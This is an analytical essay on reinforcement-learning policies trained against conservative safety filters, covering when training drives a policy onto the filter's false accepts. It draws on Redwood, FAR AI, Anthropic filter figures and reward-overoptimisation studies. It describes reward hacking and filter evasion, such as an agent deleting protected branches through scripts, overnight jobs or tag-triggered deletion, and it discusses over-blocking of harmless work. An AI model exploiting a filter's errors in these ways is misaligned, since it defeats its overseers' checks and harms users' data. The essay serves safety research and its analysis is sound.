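# Policies trained against a conservative safety filter: when they exploit it, when they become useless, and when they do neither

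## The policy, the filter and the two kinds of error

A safety filter is an automatic check on an AI system's actions before they take effect. The system proposes something, such as a command to run or a paragraph to show a user, and the filter accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the system may draw another proposal or take a fallback action (refusing, stopping, or asking a person). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. The term also applies to a language model choosing its next sentence. Filters are common in robotics. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that override a machine's chosen action before the machine enters a state from which it can no longer avoid failure. Developers of language models now put filters around chatbots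 and around agents that act on a computer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run behind such a filter. Programmers keep separate lines of work, called branches, on their own machines and on a server they share with colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies, and the deletion was irreversible. A good filter rejects that command but lets the agent delete a local branch whose contents are already in the main code, since otherwise the agent cannot do the job.

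### A threshold on estimated harm

The policy proposes an action *a*, and the filter estimates the probability *t(a)* that *a* is harmful, given the request and whatever else the filter can see. The filter rejects *a* if *t(a)* ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold, and accepts it otherwise. The accepted set is all the actions that score below τ in a given situation. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) models the screening of language-model outputs with the same rule.

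Suppose *t* is 0.0001 for listing the branches, 0.02 for deleting a merged local branch, and 0.3 for deleting the matching branches on the server. (These numbers are invented; Anthropic's filter outputs yes or no.) With τ at 0.5, all three actions pass, including the harmful server deletion. With τ at 0.1, the filter stops only the server deletion. With τ at 0.01, it also stops the harmless local deletion, and the agent can do little more than list the branches.

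A false accept is an unsafe action that the filter lets through, and a false reject is a safe action that it blocks. Lowering τ can only remove actions from the accepted set, so for a given *t* it can remove false accepts and create false rejects, but not the reverse. A conservative filter, which rejects any action it cannot classify as safe with confidence, is designed to allow more false rejects in order to reduce false accepts.

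Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show roughly how much one kind of error rises as the other falls. Its filter works in two stages. A fast check, instructed to err towards blocking, looks at each action, and a slower check reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of them. Running both stages is the lenient setting, and the fast check alone would be the strict one. The slower stage makes a fresh judgement rather than applying a higher τ to the same score, but it can only enlarge the accepted set, so the errors move in the same direction as they would under a higher τ. Each cell below gives the share of its row, first at the lenient setting and then at the strict one.

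| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is safe** | Correct accept: 99.6% → 91.5% | False reject: 0.4% → 8.5% |
| **Action is unsafe** | False accept: 17% → 6.6% | Correct reject: 83% → 93.4% |

The upper row is based on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, and the lower row on 52 dangerous ones. The 17% is therefore about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside, the same tightening reduced false accepts from 5.7% to 1.8%. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

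Safe actions far outnumber dangerous ones, so percentages make the trade-off between the two kinds of error look more even than it is. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones. The strict setting would stop about ten more of those than the lenient setting, but it would also block about 8,100 more safe actions.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. Let a false accept have loss *A* and a false reject have loss *R*. The expected loss is *t(a)·A* from accepting an action and *(1 − t(a))·R* from rejecting it, and the two are equal when *t(a)* equals τ = *R/(A + R)*. A developer who regards a false accept as 99 times as bad as a false reject should reject anything with at least a 1% chance of harm. Ball and Haupt give a more general condition, that passing an output and rejecting it have equal value at the best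 threshold.

The formula relies on the strong assumption that *t* is calibrated, meaning that one in a hundred of the actions scored at 1% is harmful. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had recognised the dangerous part of the command but had mistaken something the user said for permission that covered the action. A low τ does not stop an unsafe action that the filter scores near zero. Calibration also depends on which actions the agent proposes. If an agent proposes deletions out of habit, perhaps one in a hundred of its commands scored at 1% is harmful, but the proportion could be far higher if the developer's training has given the agent a reason to seek out harmful commands with low scores.

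### Three ways to combine a policy with a filter

The simplest arrangement is screening, in which the developer filters the outputs of a trained policy without training it further. The policy is usually a generator, a model that only writes text. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, described such a system in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). His team did not fine-tune the generator. A classifier trained to sort texts into acceptable and unacceptable checked its outputs, and anyone who wanted a safe output could keep drawing samples until one passed.

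When a deployed agent retries after a rejection, it similarly searches for an action the filter will accept. Claude Code gives its agent the reason for the rejection, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three rejections in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user. Unless the developer trains on those sessions, the agent will be no better at finding acceptable actions next time.

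Alternatively, the developer can make the filter part of the environment in which the policy learns. Oh and colleagues formalise this as a filtered Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a learner that moves from state to state, choosing actions and receiving rewards. In the filtered version, the policy in state *s* proposes *a*, the filter turns it into a permitted action φ(*s*, *a*), and both the next state and the reward depend on φ(*s*, *a*). For example, a developer might train the branch-cleaning agent on thousands of repositories with its filter switched on, rewarding it for tidiness. If the filter replaces a deletion with a question to the user, the agent receives the reward for asking the question. The reward has no separate term for the filter's intervention. However, a harmful deletion that the filter misses earns the same reward as a harmless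 one, because both tidy the repository equally well. This problem does not arise if the filter is least-restrictive, blocking every unsafe action and no safe one, which is the case that Oh and colleagues analyse.

In the remaining arrangement, the filter's score is all or part of the training reward. A simple version of the reward is *u(a) − λt(a)*, where *u* measures usefulness and λ sets the weight on safety. Ball and Haupt call it a common strategy to fine-tune a generator so that the filter rejects its outputs less often, using the filter's signal either directly or through data about which outputs people prefer. The branch-cleaning agent would now get a higher reward for a command that scores 0.02 than for one that scores 0.3. It could lower its score by deleting less, or by finding a command that makes the same deletion but scores lower. Anthropic prevents one exploit of this kind in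 Claude Code by showing the filter only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action.

Screening with a filter is different from training against it, even if the filter is the same. The AI Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a story about looking for a French speaker. One character asks people to translate a phrase, and the first to manage it does speak French. Another, Bob, puts up a poster promising a million pounds to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French. Someone who speaks no French walks past, gets ChatGPT to translate the sentence and takes the money. The test is just as hard in both cases, but in Bob's version people know what will win the money and have time to prepare, so passing is no longer evidence that someone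 speaks French.

The post concedes that screening also has limits. In its hypothetical example, detectors test whole models for misalignment, only 1% of candidates are aligned, and an aligned candidate is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. By Bayes' rule, a candidate that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned, so a weak filter adds little even when nothing has been trained against it.

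### Shlegeris's proposal of 2021

The question of how conservative a filter can be while leaving the policy useful comes from a September 2021 proposal by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He suggested training a classifier to be conservative by default about anything it cannot reliably classify. The policy would then do only things that the classifier can clearly classify as safe.

He required that the classifier never pass a dangerous output as safe, and that it not reject so many safe outputs that the policy's work becomes substantially worse. The first requirement is deliberately stricter. It allows no false accepts, while the second allows many false rejects as long as the accepted set still contains something nearly as good. Such a filter can work without correctly classifying everything the policy might do. If it cannot determine whether a colleague still needs a branch on the server,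 it rejects the deletion. This does no harm if the agent has another way to help, which it probably does most of the time. The proposal assumes that ordinary requests have an obviously safe answer and that caution on the rest makes the policy's work only slightly worse.

Redwood tried the idea on fiction. A language model continued short pieces of stories, and the classifier had to reject every continuation in which someone came to harm. These continuations stood in for behaviour that a future system must never show. To preserve quality, the team wanted people comparing filtered and unfiltered continuations to prefer the filtered one about half the time. Early classifiers, set so that quality barely dropped, still let through some obvious injuries. The project began with screening, but Shlegeris planned to then train a single generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier as its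 reward model, because running a generator and a classifier repeatedly for each sentence looked too expensive to be competitive.

Developers have since deployed filters on much the same principle. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the cybersecurity filters on its Claude models to block some requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

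### Why false rejects matter to a developer

A filter that rejects everything satisfies the first requirement perfectly. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares this to doing nothing about AI safety, which he calls "equally unacceptable" to an unsafe plan because it leaves the world where it would have been anyway. He asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the proposed system without losing that lead (training competitiveness), and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want done (performance competitiveness). A filter can be judged similarly, by how close the filtered policy comes in quality and cost to the same policy without the filter. If the gap is wide, a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to weaken the filter, and customers will be tempted to switch to a developer without one.

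*Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews how companies screen their traffic, reports figures for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which check both users' prompts and the model's answers. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation.

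Such an average doesn't show where the false rejects fall. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filter wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. So false rejects most affect people doing specialised work, who also have the most to gain from a capable model. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false rejects at the same level of robustness, which suggests that much of the loss came from a poor *t*, which a developer can improve without increasing false accepts.

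According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted to a weaker model, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Two months later, a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, but the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for the successor, Fable 5.1, this time because the model's cyber capabilities had grown, and accepted that some harmless requests would stay blocked.

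False rejects do less obvious harm when the fallback is to ask a person, because each one interrupts that person, and people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who had to approve actions by hand approved 97% of them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the automatic filter. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The absolute rates may not carry over to real work, since this was a vendor's study of its own product, in a test environment where the testers had no code of their own to lose. Still, the decline within a session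 suggests that having a filter ask more often may not make it safer.

A policy trained against a conservative filter can therefore fail in two ways. It can exploit the filter by learning the unsafe actions that the filter still accepts, or it can become useless because the actions the filter accepts have too little value for the filtered policy to be worth running. A single filter can cause both failures. If it blocks most of the useful safe actions, the highest-reward action left may be an unsafe one that the filter wrongly accepts. The question is when a policy and its filter avoid both failures.

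## Why training concentrates a policy on the filter's false accepts

In 2022 Redwood Research estimated that, with an early version of its injury filter set to a conservative threshold, 0.003% of the story continuations it passed would contain an injury, compared with 2.5% in the original data. A 0.003% share of false accepts may be tolerable for a generator that isn't trained against the filter. Training a policy against the filter can raise that share enormously, even if the filter doesn't change, because the policy learns to propose the cases that the filter wrongly accepts. Whether this happens depends largely on how much reward those cases earn.

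### How reward shifts the odds

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually start from a model that imitates human text and subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from that model. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes training on human feedback this way.

For a single situation, let *p₀(a)* be the probability that the starting policy gives to an accepted action *a*, and let *r(a)* be the reward for *a*. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

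Σ π(*a*) *r(a)* − (1/β) Σ π(*a*) ln[π(*a*)/*p₀(a)*],

where both sums run over the accepted set. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when π equals *p₀* and grows as the two move apart. A large β makes it cheap to leave the starting policy, so β measures the optimization pressure. The best policy is

π\*(*a*) = *p₀(a)* exp(β*r(a)*) / *Z*,

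where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the second formula for *r(a)* and put the result into the first. The objective becomes (1/β)[ln *Z* − KL(π‖π\*)]. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well.

Training thus multiplies each action's starting probability by an exponential in its reward. Suppose every false accept gets *D* more reward than every safe accepted action. The constant *Z* cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of a false accept relative to a safe accepted action by exp(β*D*). Rejected proposals get the fallback action's reward, which changes *Z* but not these odds.

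The table applies the formula to a filter with the 0.003% rate and to one with ten times fewer false accepts.

| β*D* | Odds multiplied by | Final share, starting from 3 in 100,000 | Final share, starting from 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.00002% | 0.000002% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 40% | 6% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 99% | 91% |

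Suppose the branch-cleaning agent's reward is the fraction of old branches it removes. Each safe clean-up removes 60% of them, and a server deletion that the filter misses removes them all. Then *D* is 0.4, and a β of 25 gives β*D* = 10. An agent that started with three bad deletions in 100,000 now makes them 40% of the time. (The rewards and β are invented.)

Reducing the starting share of false accepts has only a logarithmic effect. If *q* is that share, false accepts reach half of the policy's accepted actions when β*D* = ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*]. This is 3.7 for the 2.5% of injuries in the original stories and 10.4 for the 0.003% after filtering, so the filter raises the threshold considerably. But removing nine-tenths of the remaining false accepts adds only another 2.3. At β = 25, an increase of 0.09 in *D* would cancel that gain, and a stricter filter threshold could cause such an increase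 by blocking some of the best safe actions.

Rewards usually vary within each group. Training then multiplies the odds of a false accept by the average of exp(β*r*) over the false accepts, divided by the same average over the safe accepted actions. At high β, the few actions with the highest rewards dominate both averages. False accepts can therefore have a lower average reward and still come to make up most of the accepted actions, if one of them has a higher reward than every safe accepted action. If only one false accept in a thousand has the advantage *D*, those with the advantage start at 3 in 100 million accepted actions, and β*D* has to reach about 17 before they make up half.

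Even before training, an agent that takes many actions per task is more likely to produce a false accept in any given task. If 3 in 100,000 of its actions are false accepts, independently, then about 0.3% of hundred-action tasks contain at least one. If we treat the whole task as a single action in the formula, a β*D* of 5 raises that to 31% of tasks. This treatment is exact only in a predictable environment.

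The same result holds without the penalty. In an idealised algorithm, each update multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η*r(a)*), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After *k* updates the policy is proportional to *p₀(a)* exp(η*k r(a)*). This is the earlier formula with β = η*k*, so training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Real training is noisier, and an update that makes one action more likely also affects similar actions, so the formula is only a rough guide to the size of the shift.

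### When false accepts pay no more than safe actions

If *D* is zero, training does not change the odds, and if *D* is negative, training makes false accepts rarer. So the argument does not show that every policy trained under a filter will exploit it.

If the reward is 1 for any accepted output and 0 for any rejected one, *D* is zero, and the best policy moves into the accepted set without favouring any part of it. A graded score is riskier. If the reward is the classifier's estimated probability that a continuation is safe, *D* is positive for any continuation that describes an injury but that the classifier scores as safer than an ordinary harmless sentence. Shlegeris's plan at Redwood Research to use the classifier as a reward model could have involved a graded score.

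In its 2022 report, Redwood Research proposed a more efficient variant. Developers would train the generator to about 99.9% reliability, build the classifier into the same network, and use it to filter the generator's outputs, adding perhaps 0.1% overhead. If that classifier also supplies the training reward, the final filter catches the remaining outputs the classifier rejects but passes every false accept the generator has learned to produce.

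*D* also differs between situations. Shlegeris found that fewer than 1% of randomly chosen fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, since most fiction is not fight scenes. A reward for good writing does little to favor injuries in a conversation over tea, but it may favor them in a sword fight, which may read badly if nobody gets hurt. A developer who measures *D* over all prompts could find it close to zero and miss the few prompts on which it is large.

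### Three conditions for exploitation

Training produces an exploit only if the policy can reach some of the filter's false accepts, they earn more reward than the safe alternatives, and the policy finds them during training.

The formula can only multiply a starting probability, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. Language models give almost every string of text at least a small probability, so a developer who wants to make an action impossible usually has to withhold the means to carry it out. An agent without a password for the shared server cannot delete branches on it, even if the filter accepts the command. A more capable policy can carry out more actions, because it can get clever scripts to work where a weaker policy's attempts would fail and earn no reward.

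A policy has an incentive to exploit false accepts when they earn more reward than the safe actions the filter allows. A developer can therefore remove the incentive by making those safe actions earn more, without correcting any of the filter's errors.

Whether training finds the filter's errors depends partly on how many proposals the policy makes. If 3 in 100,000 proposals are false accepts, a policy that makes 10,000 proposals in training has a 26% chance of hitting at least one. With 100,000 proposals, the chance is 95%. Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would cost about $10,000, because people would have to label about 30,000 continuations. Training does not need those labels, because the policy gets the reward whether or not anyone knows the output was harmful.

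Random sampling is also a slow way to find failures. Redwood's contractors started from an injurious text and edited it while watching the classifier's score change, finding a failure every 13 minutes for about $8. Their software suggested replacement words, but in later tests it only doubled their speed, so deliberate search accounted for most of the saving. The contractors could write continuations that the generator would hardly ever produce, so their rate doesn't apply to a policy in training. But reinforcement learning has a similar advantage over random sampling when near misses receive partial reward. If only the complete exploit is rewarded, the policy first has to find it by chance.

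Training can concentrate a policy on the filter's false accepts even if the policy doesn't intend to deceive anyone or represent the filter at all. In a simple algorithm, the policy samples an action, the filter passes it, the environment returns a reward, and the update makes the action more likely if the reward was above average. The update applies the same rule to the server deletion that the filter missed as to an honest clean-up, but strengthens the deletion more. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that, in training generally, the optimization process can push towards an exploit even if the system it produces is not aiming for one. A policy that did aim for one might need fewer trials, especially if it could query the filter or read its code.

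Developers can also do some of the searching for false accepts. The same essay points out that a developer is unlikely to abandon an expensive system because it failed one check, and will more likely adjust the training and try again. Each retry is another chance to produce a system that passes for the wrong reason, even if the check never contributes to the reward.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

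Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a version of this problem that can be stated without probabilities. A system judges some plan *X* to be best, but its programmers dislike *X* and add a penalty that covers it. The next-best plan may then be the one most like *X* that does not trigger the penalty.

The article's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, and the programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, and it considers inventing one that is not listed. Once they penalise the AI for administering any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin. Later it considers paying people to administer it, and then an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each penalty appears to work until the AI becomes capable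 enough to think of another option.

The formula shows why patches of this kind do so little. Blocking an action removes it from the accepted set and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions without changing their ratios. Whatever made *X* earn high reward usually makes similar actions earn high reward too. If the filter blocks the usual command for deleting branches on the server, the agent could write a script that sends the server the same request, or schedule a job to delete them overnight. Either would leave the repository just as tidy.

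Yudkowsky expects the problem only when a system searches for whatever satisfies some criterion, in a domain too rich for people to list all the relevant options, and without a complete specification of what they value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who wants to forbid the centre square can check every other square and be sure that none is equivalent. Chess is too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of good play. An agent with access to a company's servers has more options than people can list and no complete specification of what they value.

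He concludes that filters should be conservative, allowing an AI to take only actions in categories that people have positively approved, rather than any action not on a list of prohibitions. Such a filter would reject both the script and the overnight job unless it recognised them as harmless. But a learned classifier has to decide which actions belong to the approved categories, and the same search can find any unsafe action that it wrongly places there.

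The alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed with the reasoning but doubted that sensible people would build such a system. He wrote that a design that maximises something and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so the problem is a reason to drop the design. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's alternatives, agents that act on human approval, would also turn out to maximise something over a rich space. Reinforcement learning under a learned filter is less crude than a list of banned drugs, because the filter can generalise to actions that nobody listed. But it still searches for high reward within a boundary that is wrong in places, so Yudkowsky's preconditions can hold.

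A related idea of his, Goodhart's curse, covers errors in the reward as well as in the filter. According to Arbital's summary, if *V* is what people value and *U* is an imperfect measure of it, optimizing for high *U* tends to find cases where *U* exceeds *V*. Here *U* is the reward for an accepted action, and *V* is the action's value after counting its harm. The two are about equal for most safe clean-ups, but *U* is much higher than *V* when the filter wrongly accepts a server deletion, because *U* includes the tidiness but not the colleagues' lost work.

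### Whether a more capable filter is enough

FAR AI's essay gives reasons to doubt that making the filter more capable than the policy would be enough to prevent exploitation. It treats a filter as one kind of "helper", its term for any machine-learning system that developers use to train or check a main system. It assesses the danger by the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, the essay rates the ability as medium and both the incentive and the overall risk as high. It rates imitation learning low to medium, because the main system is trained only to match human demonstrations and gains nothing from fooling the helper. The essay acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

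Its main evidence that a weaker system can beat a stronger one comes from Go. FAR AI's researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It was winning decisively against the ordinary version after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, and against a hardened version after 6%. KataGo still lost 76% of games when it examined 10 million positions, although it needs to examine only about 2,000 to play at a superhuman level.

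These results show that a system can be much better than its opponent in general and still make errors that the opponent can find, but not how often a policy would find such errors in a safety filter. The adversary was rewarded only for beating KataGo and could play as many games as it needed. A policy rewarded for tidying repositories gains from the filter's mistakes only when they help it tidy. The essay includes the caveat that results in Go may not generalise, although the researchers chose the game because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit.

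### The argument from shared knowledge

Redwood Research's 2022 report argues that a policy should have trouble finding errors in a well-trained filter. The team had considered training a policy to write injurious texts that the classifier would pass, so that it could train the classifier on them, but expected the attempt to fail. A policy and a classifier built from the same pretrained model know roughly the same things. If the policy can learn to produce some set of injurious texts reliably, then the classifier, given equivalent training data, should also have been able to learn that those texts are injurious, so none of them would get past it.

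The team never ran the experiment because it thought the idea too unpromising, and its own classifier and generator came from different base models. In a note later added above this argument and several others, the team wrote that the questions were subtler than it had thought and that it could "no longer completely stand by" its claims. It did not specify which claims it meant, so the note weakens the argument without showing where the argument goes wrong.

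Shlegeris had made a similar point the year before, called "no free lunch for classifier mistakes", when he was looking for efficient ways to find texts that his classifier got wrong. He argued that any method that locates the classifier's mistakes could also run at deployment and help to prevent them. If a second model detects injuries that the first one misses, for example, the developer can use both. The exception is labelling texts that only just pass, which does work. If the threshold is 99% confidence and the classifier is calibrated, texts that it rates 99.1% likely to be safe contain nine times as many errors as texts that it rates at 99.9%.

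In another of his examples, the classifier has rejected 99 continuations of a prompt and accepts the hundredth, which makes that acceptance more suspect than usual. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter misses one unsafe continuation in a thousand and accepts half of the safe ones. On a prompt where 2.5% of continuations are unsafe, about one accepted continuation in 20,000 is a false accept. On a prompt where 99% are unsafe, it is about one in six. The system could therefore become more conservative with every rejection.

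Shlegeris accepted that some of these improvements, such as running several classifiers on every output, would cost too much to be competitive. A developer might instead train a single model to imitate the classifiers.

Training a policy against a filter is a way of finding the filter's mistakes, so the no-free-lunch argument ought to apply to it. The obvious signal of a mistake is a large increase in an action's probability, but this can't separate false accepts from safe actions with the same reward. According to the formula, training multiplies an action's probability under *p₀* by exp(*βr*(*a*))/*Z*, which depends on the action only through its reward. If a false accept becomes 20,000 times as likely, so does an excellent safe action with the same reward. The developer can use this ratio to decide which actions to examine, but someone still has to judge which of them are harmful.

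The need for such judgements also weakens the argument from shared knowledge, which assumes that the classifier has training data equivalent to the policy's. Suppose that the developer labels 100,000 accepted actions from the starting policy. At the 0.003% rate, about three of them are false accepts. After training at a β*D* of 10, false accepts make up 40% of the policy's accepted actions. The classifier has learned from only three examples of them, while the policy has received a reward for every one it tried.

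During training, the policy also learns facts that were not in the shared base model. After working on thousands of repositories, the branch-cleaning agent may have found that one company's overnight maintenance script deletes any branch with a certain tag. The agent can then delete a branch by tagging it, and the tagging command looks harmless to a filter that has no information about the script. Shared pretraining does not supply this information. The developer would also have to give the filter information about the environment, or at least about what the commands did to it.

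A policy can learn a harmful action without recognising the harm. Shlegeris gave an example in which priests turn their deadly spells on a character called Fil, and the continuation reads, "A few did. And they were successful." The classifier passed it. Smaller language models that continued the story wrote as if nothing bad had happened to Fil, so they had apparently missed the harm too. Shlegeris did not count such cases as failures, because he was concerned with AI systems that cause harm intentionally. But reward training reinforces a continuation that earns a high reward, whether or not the policy recognises the harm in it. If the policy and the filter come from the same base model, they may well miss the same harms for the same reason.

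Arbital's *Informed oversight* states more precisely what a filter would have to achieve. An overseer rewards an agent according to its own estimate of how good each action is. From the agent's point of view, maximising that reward is equivalent to doing good if the estimate is efficient relative to the agent. This roughly means that the agent cannot predict where the overseer will be wrong. The article warns that this is hard to achieve even for an overseer smarter than the agent. Training makes it harder, because each rewarded false accept is evidence about where the overseer goes wrong. An estimate that was efficient relative to the starting policy may not be efficient relative to the policy after a million updates.

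Redwood's argument is more convincing about a filter that the developer keeps retraining. If people label the policy's current actions and the classifier learns from those labels, its data can catch up with the policy's. The knowledge it shares with the policy should then help it to generalise from a few examples, especially if, as a footnote to FAR AI's essay suggests, an exploit is easier to recognise than to produce. According to the essay, such retraining can fail if the policy finds new errors faster than people can correct the old ones, or if it learns to produce actions that fool the labellers too.

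## What happened when policies were trained against a learned judge

Researchers need a second measure of quality or harm, not used in training, to tell whether a policy is exploiting a learned judge. If the judge's scores rise while the second measure stays flat or gets worse, the policy is exploiting the judge's errors. The first systematic experiments of this kind used reward models, which are trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. More recent experiments used safety classifiers and graders of maths answers, and some found no exploitation.

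### Over-optimization of reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by treating a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

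They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so the policy itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves that fitted the gain in gold score were

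*d*(*g* − *hd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(*g* − *h* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *g* and *h* are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *g*/2*h* and is back at the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(*g*/*h* − 1) and takes about 2.7 times that distance to fall back to zero.

With invented values of *g* = 1 and *h* = 0.25, quality under best-of-*n* peaks at a KL of 4. Since the KL of best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, this means choosing from about 150 answers. Quality would fall back to its starting level only at a KL of 16, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

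Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy will keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping. A filter's false accepts can have the same cause. Random noise in the proxy would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Every two points of extra score then bring one point of extra quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall.

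Gold scores were higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Penalising KL in the reward worked like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

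*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that over-optimization can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

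Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling and may exploit the proxy instead. Ten times as much data moves that point by at most 2.3, the same small return that a developer gets from removing nine-tenths of a filter's false accepts.

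Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √ln *M*, although ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts how much a developer gains by retraining the judge during policy training. If the policy covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted extra gain is *hd* ln *k*. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but the survey cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimization with diminishing gains.

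### Maths graders that accept wrong answers

For maths problems, researchers can check the judge against the correct answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems. Each judge was a frozen language model that read the problem and solution without seeing the reference answer, and the reward was its estimated probability that the solution was correct. For each judge, Wang set a score threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then counted the wrong answers that scored above it.

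Across twelve pairings of policy and judge, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training, and between 47% and 99% after 100 to 150 steps. Average accuracy on new problems did not improve by more than four percentage points in any pairing. In the worst case, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% under a judge with one billion parameters, which came to accept practically everything the policy wrote.

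To test whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the cause in its case. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved much under any reward.

Most of the errors the judge accepted were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. The judge, a model with seven billion parameters, accepted one solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

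That judge was about fifteen times the size of the smaller policy and still ended up accepting 47% of the policy's wrong answers. Another judge of the same size, from a different model family, ended up accepting 89%. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were generally exploited less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. With only twelve pairings, Wang could not establish whether the judge's accuracy mattered more than its advantage over the policy. Still, the results support FAR AI's doubt that making the filter more capable than the policy would be enough.

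### Safety judges in the reward

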